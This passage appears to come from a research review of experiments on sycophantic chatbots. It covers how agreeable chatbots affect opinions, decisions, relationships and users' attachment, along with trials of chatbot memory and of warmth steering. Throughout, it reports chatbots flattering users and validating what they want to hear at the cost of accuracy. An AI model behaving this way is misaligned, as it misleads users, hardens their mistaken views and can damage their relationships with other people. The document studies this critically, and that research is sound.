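Experiments on political opinions can separate the two directions, because a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs instead. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which was about gun control for everyone outside the control group. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the person's view, told it to challenge that view, or gave it no instructions. Participants rated their opinion and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

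Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that with the validating chatbot, opinions became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and certainty rose by 4.04 points. With the challenging chatbot, opinions became 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

Agreement and disagreement therefore moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions. If the same is true of quarrels, the agreeable chatbot would account for only about half of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. The result for the chatbot without instructions may be more relevant to everyday use, since few users tell a chatbot to validate them.

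The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a disagreeing one. When the chatbots only validated or disagreed, the researchers found no such difference. However, people's enjoyment of the conversation depended on validation.

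This supports the selection mechanism in the mathematical models and fits the results of the number puzzle. But contradicting people was less effective than giving them representative evidence. When Batista and Griffiths told their chatbot to give examples that contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, about half the share who found it with random examples.

Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. After talking to an agreeing chatbot, they also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people can nevertheless detect flattery when researchers ask about it directly. People rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (d = 2.32).

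The two findings are compatible if people notice agreement but do not count it as bias. A chatbot that lists evidence for gun control looks well informed to someone who believes that gun control saves lives. Maya might admit that her chatbot always agrees with her and still think it is right about Dana.

### Advice that brings people closer together

The largest experiment comparing chatbot users with people who had no chatbot had results in the opposite direction. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or dividing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, for example towards sending the stranger little or a substantial amount. They then made the decision either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to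 one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and its tone was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet the average choices of the two camps moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for a prediction, 82.3% had expected the camps to move apart, as they should have if the chatbot pushed people further in the direction they already favoured.

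Extra sycophancy weakened the effect but did not reverse it. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the distance between the camps did not differ significantly from that among people who had decided alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain this by arguing that the conversations contained useful information despite their slant. At a ratio of 1.63 to 1, 38% of the arguments still went against the user's leaning, and the camps moved closer together when that share was higher. People also became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. If users expect some flattery, they can discount it and keep the information. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their first leaning more than others did, which fits this account, though frequent users may differ in other ways too.

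It is less clear that the same would happen with a quarrel. A chatbot can give a user new information about the stock market, but all its information about Dana comes from Maya. Participants had also formed their leanings only moments earlier, and most had no history with the problems. Still, the effect was no weaker in moral or subjective tasks than in others, so it does not depend on having a correct answer to look up.

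Conlon and Schwardmann criticise the earlier experiments for comparing one specially instructed chatbot with another, which cannot show the effect of consulting a chatbot rather than deciding alone. This criticism applies fully to the study of quarrels, but only partly to Rathje and colleagues, who also had a control group and a chatbot without instructions. The two teams, Rathje's and Conlon and Schwardmann's, largely agree about ordinary chatbots, since neither found that they made people more extreme.

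Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also compared specially instructed chatbots with an ordinary one, using the more recent GPT-5.4-mini. They had 200 people discuss stronger content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics, each with one of four versions: an objective one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, or the ordinary one. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on willingness to repair a quarrel. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary one.

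### Being told that the chatbot cares

A user's expectations can start a feedback loop before the chatbot has agreed with anything. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with an older generation of chatbots in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. They asked 310 people to use a mental health companion for about half an hour. They first told one group that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, another that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

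What the researchers said beforehand did not change the software, but it strongly affected what people thought of it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People in the first group also rated its mental health advice more highly.

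People's expectations affected the chatbot through what they wrote. Those who thought it cared wrote more positively. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so a warm message tends to produce a warm reply. That reply seems to confirm that the chatbot cares, and the user's next message can be warmer still. When people thought it was manipulative, the tone became more negative in the same way. The difference in tone grew during the conversation, so the loop amplified the expectation within half an hour and without any stored memory.

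This is one of the few experiments that show both the user's influence on the chatbot and the chatbot's apparent influence on the user. However, its measure of growth was the tone of the text, which can become warmer without any change in the user's beliefs. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. This would be expected if the loop depends on the chatbot picking up the user's tone, but it could also be because GPT-3 was more convincing as something that cares.

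Comparing people by what they came to believe also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because the 44% who accepted the warning may have been more suspicious to begin with. A cleaner test would use a chatbot that stays neutral however the user writes, so that its replies could not cause any drift in the user's tone. The researchers proposed a similar study, with chatbots biased slightly against the user's expectations.

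Later work has followed up parts of this result. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a study in which high expectations of an AI improved people's performance, as a placebo might. *Watching AI Think* (2026) tested the visible "thinking" that many current chatbots display before they answer. Participants brought problems with their habits or feelings to a chatbot that displayed thinking that emphasised emotional support, thinking that emphasised expertise, or no thinking. The emotional version led some participants to expect deep empathy, and they were disappointed when the answer did not provide it.

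Users' expectations are therefore not always self-fulfilling. In the 2023 experiment, users' warmth helped to produce the replies they had expected. In the later one, the display led users to expect more than the answer delivered, which would tend to slow a feedback loop.

Memory could let such a loop resume where it stopped, for instance if a note recorded that Maya likes a sympathetic tone. None of these experiments tested that, because their chatbots had no notes from earlier conversations. The researchers also measured views and feelings within minutes of the conversation, and even a large effect may disappear before the user next opens the chatbot. A later three-week trial of agreeable advice found no effect on blame.

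### What people prefer and what training does with it

Even an effect that fades within a day can feed the slow loop, because companies can record a user's approval immediately and train the next model on it. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality than the critical one's. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Rathje and colleagues' participants also chose agreeing chatbots over disagreeing ones.

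Training can magnify even small differences like these. The gap in quality corresponds to a d of about 0.33, calculated from the paper's confidence interval. If raters' scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the critical chatbot about 59% of the time. A chatbot trained to win such comparisons may give agreeable answers much more often than that, unless another goal, such as accuracy, counts against them. The network that judged faces exaggerated a slight majority in its training data for a similar reason.

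*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement*, the mental health commentary cited earlier, describes a related loop in which users return to a chatbot because it agrees with them, and so receive more agreement. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they intended to return but did not observe whether they did.

However, users do not always prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. Naveed and Fain's participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker.

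The studies suggest that users' approval rises as a chatbot moves from outright criticism to roughly the level of agreement that chatbots already show, and then levels off or falls. If so, training on approval would make it hard to sell a franker chatbot but would not push flattery up indefinitely. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

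A stable level of sycophancy can still be too high. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the answers to factual questions, Naveed and Fain's objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. A company that chose among the four versions by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one. Harm to users was harder to detect. In a second study, 198 people revised two emails using the chatbots' feedback, and the quality of the final versions did not differ significantly between chatbots.

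Sycophancy can also increase when a company trains a model for another quality, such as warmth (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*). The level of sycophancy people prefer may also change. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users learn to discount the amount of flattery they are used to, so only flattery beyond that amount affects their choices. If so, a new model that flatters a little more than the last would influence users' choices until they adjusted. Researchers would have to follow the same people from one model to the next to find out whether they would then want still more flattery.

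## Trials that switched the chatbot's memory on and off

Even a chatbot without memory can give agreeable answers, which can shift people's views within minutes. Two large trials, one lasting five days and the other four weeks, tested what memory adds by randomly choosing whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In both, people clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no detectable effect on how close they felt to it in the five-day trial or how much they liked it in the four-week trial.

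### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day had a set topic: what they valued in a relationship, how they showed affection, their boundaries with a particular person, a time when someone had hurt them, and a difficult conversation they needed to have.

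Each person used one of three chatbots, assigned at random. The control group's chatbot started every day with no information about the user. The memory group's chatbot received a summary of all earlier conversations, which a language model updated after each day. The survey group's chatbot received a description of the user based on a long questionnaire about personality, values, politics, recent life events and hobbies. Everyone filled in the questionnaire, but only this group's chatbot received information from it.

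After each session, participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the last. Akbulut and colleagues report the rise as d = 0.19 per session, but they calculate d unusually, dividing by the variation that remains after allowing for each person's own level and trend. Closeness varied much more between people, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The rise over all five days was a little more than a quarter of that standard deviation.

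Memory had no detectable effect on closeness. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the survey and 4.16 with neither, and it grew at similar rates in all three groups. The memory group rated its chatbot as much more personalised than the control group did (d = 0.67), so the lack of effect was not due to people overlooking the personalisation. Participants in all three groups also came to see their chatbot as more competent and more useful over time.

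The trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the rise in closeness may have come from participants getting used to the study. The topics also became more personal, which may be why people rated the later conversations as deeper.

### Where memory made a difference

The table compares the memory group with the control group, using the paper's own version of d. A positive number means the memory group had the higher value.

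| Outcome | d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, growth per session | 0.03 | not significant |
| Self-rated depth of conversation, growth per session | 0.04 | not significant |
| Disclosures counted in messages, growth per session | 0.08 | p = 0.011 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | not significant |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17 | p = 0.027 |
| Willingness to act on advice, first session | −0.35 | p = 0.003 |
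| Finding it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23 | p = 0.003 |
| Finding it acceptable to seek care from chatbots | −0.16 | p = 0.036 |
| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | not significant |

All the significant results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, so one or two could easily be due to chance. Memory had no significant effect on any of the outcomes that Akbulut and colleagues registered in advance and corrected for multiple tests.

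After the first session, the memory group was less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, although its chatbot had nothing yet to remember. That chatbot had long instructions on how to tailor answers, which the control group's lacked, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of memory. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may explain the gap. They also suggest that people may resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That could apply to the survey group, but hardly to the memory group, whose chatbot's memory was still empty.

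The number of disclosures grew faster in the memory group once there were earlier conversations to draw on, which is better evidence of an effect of memory itself. A language model counted how often people mentioned their feelings, opinions, experiences or facts about themselves. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group, and memory particularly increased the sharing of opinions and personal experiences. The memory group did not rate its conversations as more intimate, so people may have shared more without noticing.

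This concerns the third link in the loop, where the user's next message supplies material for the next note. If Maya tells a chatbot more because it remembers her, it will have more to remember. But the count does not separate complaints about Dana from fond stories about her, so more disclosure could make the notes either more one-sided or fairer.

The results on accepted suggestions come from a task on the last day. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and the researchers promised them money for each valid one. They could copy ideas from an AI assistant, whose 20 prepared suggestions included ten impossible ones, such as slicing bread. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, but not significantly more impossible ones. If memory did increase people's trust in the assistant, there is no sign that it stopped them from checking its suggestions.

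After the five days, participants overall found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from a chatbot. Memory did not add to this change, and the memory group ended up finding it slightly less acceptable than the control group did to seek advice and care.

### Did people become less comfortable asking other people?

Before and after the study, participants rated how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, and a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues write that comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups, while the survey group stayed as comfortable with friends and experts as before. The published figures don't establish that using a chatbot for advice has this side effect, which would be worrying if real.

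The paper gives no averages from before the study. It compares the advisers afterwards, adjusting for people's earlier answers. Comfort was 0.62 points lower for friends than for the chatbot on the seven-point scale, and 0.66 points lower for experts. That gap could have opened because people became more comfortable with the chatbot, without becoming less comfortable with anyone else. Also, the question was about chatbots such as ChatGPT before the study, but afterwards it was about the one the participant had just used for five days.

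The difference between the groups is better supported. The survey group was more comfortable than the control group with asking experts for advice (d = 0.29), and the difference for friends was just short of significance. The memory group did not differ significantly from the control group for any adviser. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. This explanation is less convincing because the survey group felt at least as close to its chatbot as the other groups did.

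### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the longer trial, which varied both the chatbot's memory and its manner. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people used it once and answered further questions about a month later.

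The trial randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, whether the two discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At the other extreme, the chatbot was cold and formal. This section calls the two kinds warm and cold.

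Telling a model to be warm is an unreliable way to run such an experiment, because a user can talk it into behaving differently. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the numbers inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every fragment of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers added a fixed list of the same length, known as a steering vector, to the activations at one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B:

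h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original list, v is the steering vector, and λ sets how much of v to add. A positive λ makes the answers warmer, a negative λ makes them colder, and zero leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The trial used five values of λ, from −1 to 1.

The researchers found v using thousands of example messages, each with one warm and one cold reply. Training adjusted v so that adding it made the warm reply more likely relative to the cold one, and subtracting it did the opposite. The layers before and after did not change. Simulated users then asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Models with a written personality shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

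Steering the model to be warmer also raised its score on sycophancy tests, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but people with warm chatbots probably also got more agreement, and the results cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. Typical commercial models released in 2025 were about as warm as this one at λ = 0.28.

### Liking it less and missing it more

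At first, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because the warm chatbots had become less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. People never found the warm ones significantly more helpful.

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a measure they call separation distress. Separation distress averaged about 6 points higher with warm chatbots. It rose in all groups over the month, and faster with warmer chatbots, even though participants increasingly felt that the chatbot did not understand them.

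Research on addiction distinguishes between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of participants, who reported growing distress at the end of each week while the chatbot's appeal declined. Both rose for another 45%. Using a warm chatbot instead of a cold one led to about one extra case of rising distress with declining appeal for every 23 people. Having personal conversations with a warm chatbot, instead of discussing politics with a cold one, led to about one extra case for every 11.

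The 23% is not a rate of addiction, because the classification used only whether each person's estimated trend went up or down, however slightly. Most of the rise in separation distress also came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good rather than just for the weekend. Their sadness may have been real, but distress at a single goodbye is weak evidence that a craving had been building for a month.

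Other results support the idea that the experience changed what people expected from AI. People who had warm chatbots were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had cold ones, by about 6 points, and somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Neither difference appeared a month after a single conversation, so repeated use seems to matter. People with higher separation distress also had stronger intentions to seek companionship, which Kirk and colleagues suggest could form a self-reinforcing cycle of demand. This link is only a correlation, and the trial did not track whether people later sought more AI companionship.

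Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. Appeal and attachment were highest at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and lower at the warmest setting, so a company that kept making its chatbot warmer would eventually make it less appealing.

### What memory did over four weeks

Half of the participants had a chatbot with memory. From the second day, its prompt included GPT-4o's summaries of their earlier conversations, which covered facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, and the advice the chatbot had given. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, these participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among the rest.

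Memory made no significant difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or to their emotional or social health. But it did make the chatbot seem more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 3 points out of 100, and it made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious. Warmth had much larger effects on these two ratings, of 14.5 and 11 points respectively.

Kirk and colleagues offer an explanation for the missing effects. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed considerably more personalised than the cold ones. If a friendly manner already gives the impression that a chatbot knows its user, real memory may add little. If so, memory should have a larger effect in cold chatbots than in warm ones.

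People may also care more about memory when they can compare a chatbot that has it with one that doesn't. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) showed 43 people two videos of the same talking robot head. In one, it suggested ordering pizza, and in the other, it suggested the viewer's favourite comfort food and mentioned that they had named it earlier. Viewers rated the robot with memory as more sociable (d = 0.60). In the two long trials, each person used only one version, as most users of a real product do.

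Giving a chatbot a different kind of memory has not produced a clear benefit so far. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) added data from a smart ring to a chatbot that already remembered conversations. Over four weeks, its 30 users praised the personalisation more often than 30 users without the ring data, but their stress did not fall significantly more. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random.

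### A companion that forgot corrections

In a smaller study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a companion app called PAIR for 14 days. Users described something that had happened, rated how they felt, and had a short conversation about it. Each evening a language model summarised the day in at most 150 words, which PAIR could use in later conversations. The summary covered recurring worries, what had helped, the user's corrections, and any mismatch between PAIR's reading of the user's feelings and the user's own.

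Over 1,093 sessions, people's opening descriptions became about 3.4% shorter each day, or more than a third shorter by the end, and their later messages shrank slightly faster. Yet their average rating of how helpful the conversations were rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

The interviews suggest several reasons why users explained less to the app, apart from how much it remembered. One person kept the opening short because PAIR would ask for the details anyway, and another shared less after getting the same advice repeatedly. The study had no comparison group, and five of the original 24 participants withdrew, so it cannot show that memory caused either trend. Disclosures rose in the DeepMind trial, but its participants had one long conversation a day on a set topic, while PAIR's users checked in about four times a day.

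PAIR was supposed to remember users' corrections. Six people said it incorporated them, but nine said the corrections did not last or that they eventually gave up making them. One user found that PAIR used a clarification during the conversation but later lost it. Another had to repeat a correction two or three times. In a third case, PAIR treated an event from three days earlier as current even after the user pointed out the mistake.

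Information from the first interview influenced PAIR for longer than it should have. One participant complained that PAIR "relied too heavily on what I said in the onboarding session" and treated occasional activities as regular habits. Similarly, a chatbot might keep relying on Maya's first complaint about Dana even after she says that Dana had a good excuse. The notes in Bensal and colleagues' tests usually preserved a user's change of mind, but only over one short conversation.

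Forgetting can also weaken the loop, because a forgotten grievance cannot influence the next answer. Twelve of the 19 people said that PAIR had forgotten something they had told it. The effect on the loop depends on whether PAIR is more likely to remember complaints or corrections, which Quan and colleagues did not measure.

The results on reading emotions suggest that users can't be relied on to notice a chatbot's errors. PAIR's estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant people felt matched their own ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), but its estimates of how agitated or calm they were matched poorly (0.24). The pleasantness estimates did not reliably improve over the two weeks, even though PAIR's memory included its past errors. How well people felt understood was almost unrelated to how accurate the estimates were. They felt understood when PAIR asked questions and acknowledged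 their feelings before giving advice. One person described its replies as "validating what I really wanted to hear" and later had doubts about the behaviour it had endorsed.

### How much the null results rule out

The two randomised trials make it unlikely that memory by itself quickly makes the average user much fonder of a chatbot, but their results are not equally precise. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect effects of d = 0.30 or larger and recruited somewhat fewer people than planned. With about 330 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect a true difference of d = 0.1 only about a quarter of the time. The margin of error for the growth of closeness is wide enough that memory could have sped it up by more than half.

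The four-week trial gives stronger evidence. It was able to detect a difference of about 2 points out of 100 in how much people liked the chatbot in personal and political conversations. The memory comparison also split the participants in half, so it would probably have detected a much larger effect on liking.

Both trials, however, limited the chances of a loop like Maya's developing. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw the chatbot sometimes escalate the emotional content of a conversation. They then changed its instructions to prevent this, in all three groups according to the paper. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it also removed one way a loop might have grown. But the published prompts include the instruction not to escalate only for the two personalised chatbots. If those are the prompts the trial used, the memory group had a more restrained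 chatbot than the control group, which could have hidden an effect of memory.

The personalised chatbots also had instructions, which a commercial chatbot may lack, to use only relevant information and not to fixate on a single detail about the user. The set topics were another limit, because the conversation moved to a new topic every day, while Maya's loop depends on returning to the same friend and the same grievance. Over five days, a chatbot with memory had only four chances to bring up anything from an earlier day.

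In the four-week trial, half of the participants discussed British politics with a chatbot that argued for a policy whatever they thought of it. Memory could have helped the chatbot argue more persuasively, but the chatbot did not take its position from the user, as it would have in a feedback loop. Only the half who discussed personal matters were in a situation like Maya's.

Memory could also affect a few people strongly without changing the average much. In the mathematical models, a belief grows above a threshold that most people may never reach. Suppose memory moves one person in fifty by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else unchanged. The group average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. One in fifty would be about seven people in the DeepMind trial's memory group.

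The most important gap is that neither trial reports whether a false belief grew stronger. Akbulut and colleagues had participants talk for five days about people who had hurt or drained them, then asked about the chatbot, other advisers and how well participants could cope with problems. They did not ask whether anyone had come to think worse of the friend or partner they had discussed. Kirk and colleagues collected data on whether conversations changed people's moral judgements and donations to charity, but left those results for a separate paper.

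## Trials lasting weeks: agreeable chatbots and people's view of other people

A chatbot could change how Maya feels about her friends without changing any of her beliefs about Dana. If it seems to understand her immediately, she may lose patience with a friend who needs the whole story first. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this possibility in five studies with 3,075 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026).

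The chatbots in these studies all ran on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to agree with users and support their views. For the neutral version, they let the model answer without those instructions, then had a language model remove any remaining validation. Two of the studies also included a challenging version that questioned users' reasoning. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism in their experiments on quarrels, but comparing it with neutrality better isolates the effect of agreement. However, an ordinary chatbot probably falls between the sycophantic and neutral versions, so replacing it with a neutral one might make less difference than these studies suggest.

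### What people want from friends

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be in a conversation about it with either someone close to them or an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the support it gave. The table shows the differences as effect sizes (d).

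| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Sycophantic chatbot rated above neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence about next steps | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information: practical advice and new perspectives | not significant | not significant |

The sycophantic chatbot therefore gave people more of the support they mainly want from friends, but no more useful information. Neither study compared the chatbot with a friend, so the sycophantic version could do better than the neutral one and still be a poor substitute for Dana.

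In the third study, 592 people named the friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice. They discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots, then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were slightly larger for people who had named a friend or relative rather than a partner.

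The feeling of having talked enough may matter more for the loop. In the mathematical models, other people's remarks can cancel a chatbot's confirmations, but only if the user talks to them. If Maya feels she has already discussed Dana enough, she may never raise the subject with a mutual friend who knows about the hospital. The study measured only expectations, minutes after the chat, so it doesn't show whether people skipped the later conversation or found it harder.

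### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study was a randomised trial with 1,364 people, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth had no chatbot. Participants chose from 16 topics, all designed so that the user had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical approval can do more harm in these situations than in most everyday requests, so the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect.

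The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility (roughly, how ready they were to accept that they might be wrong), and whether they rated themselves above the average person.

The fourth outcome was whether people would rather take a personal problem to the chatbot or to friends and family. People still tended to prefer friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

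The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real social contact, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. Time spent with other people did not differ between the two groups. The group without a chatbot did not complete the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so the difference could mean that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it.

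Participants in both the sycophantic and neutral groups felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and the increase was steeper in the sycophantic group. Stored notes cannot explain the increase, because the researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation. Participants remembered the earlier sessions, though, and may have learned how to explain things to the chatbot or grown used to its manner. The increases were small, and such increases aren't inevitable, since people in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial came to feel less understood.

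Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that memory could strengthen such effects, because people would need to make even less effort for a chatbot to understand them. Their trial could not test this, and the two trials that switched memory on and off found no significant effect on closeness or liking.

The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions', and people reported stronger intentions to follow it. Following it could damage a friendship even if the user's opinion of the friend stayed the same. The effects on the main outcomes were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the effects as lasting, but the trial did not follow participants after the three weeks.

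### What the mediation analysis can prove

Ibrahim and colleagues explain the lower satisfaction as the result of a comparison. In their view, effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a remainder:

Total effect = a × b + c′

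Here a is the treatment's effect on the intermediate step, b is how strongly that step is related to the outcome among people who received the same treatment, and c′ is the rest of the treatment's effect on the outcome.

The intermediate step was the gap between how well people felt understood by others and by the chatbot. This gap averaged 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group, so the effect of sycophancy on the gap (a) was about −0.43. The paper reports an indirect effect (a × b) of −0.079, which implies that each additional point of the gap was associated with about 0.18 points more satisfaction (b). The total effect on satisfaction was −0.19 points, which leaves a direct effect (c′) of about −0.11.

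By this calculation, the gap accounts for 41% of the effect. The remainder was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13), but this does not show that it was zero, because a trial of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.11 points.

Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of a, but not of b. Someone who has an argument with their sister, for example, will probably feel less understood by other people and less satisfied with their social life, whichever chatbot they use. This alone would make b positive, because the gap includes how well people feel that others understand them. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap mainly by making people feel better understood by the chatbot. Multiplying a by b could therefore produce an indirect effect even if nobody had compared their friends with a chatbot.

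Ibrahim and colleagues found that feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the lower satisfaction on its own; only the gap did. They take this as support for the comparison, but the alternative explanation also predicts it. A better test would be a trial that varied how understanding the chatbot seemed while keeping its level of agreement the same.

The paper attributes 59% of the preference for the chatbot's advice to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to feeling good afterwards. These factors overlap, so the percentages add up to 141% and cannot be separate shares of one effect.

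### Did people blame others more?

Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional study with 1,099 people to test whether satisfaction was lower because the sycophantic chatbot had given people a worse opinion of those they had quarrelled with. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

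This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that one agreeable conversation left people feeling more in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The difference was about d = 0.6 for feeling in the right, but criticism may have caused part of it. If agreement caused half the difference, its effect compared with a neutral chatbot would be about 0.3. A study with 1,099 people would almost certainly detect an effect of that size on the same measure. The choice of comparison can therefore explain the null result only if criticism caused most of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, or if people took the neutral replies as approval.

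The measures also differed, in that Cheng and colleagues asked people about themselves, including whether they had been right and whether they would apologise, whereas the additional study asked about the other person. Maya could decide she owes Dana no apology without blaming Dana, for instance if she concludes that they were both having a hard month.

The existing results can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to ask both sets of questions of people who had an agreeable, neutral or critical conversation, and of people who had none. For now, there is better evidence that an agreeable chatbot makes people feel justified than that it turns them against others. The result on blame covers only one conversation, so blame could still increase over weeks.

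### Choosing the agreeable chatbot

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The rest split fairly evenly between the other two.

People who chose the sycophantic version more often said it had understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. The share who said their choice gave the most useful advice did not differ significantly between the groups. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to be enough to reduce sycophancy.

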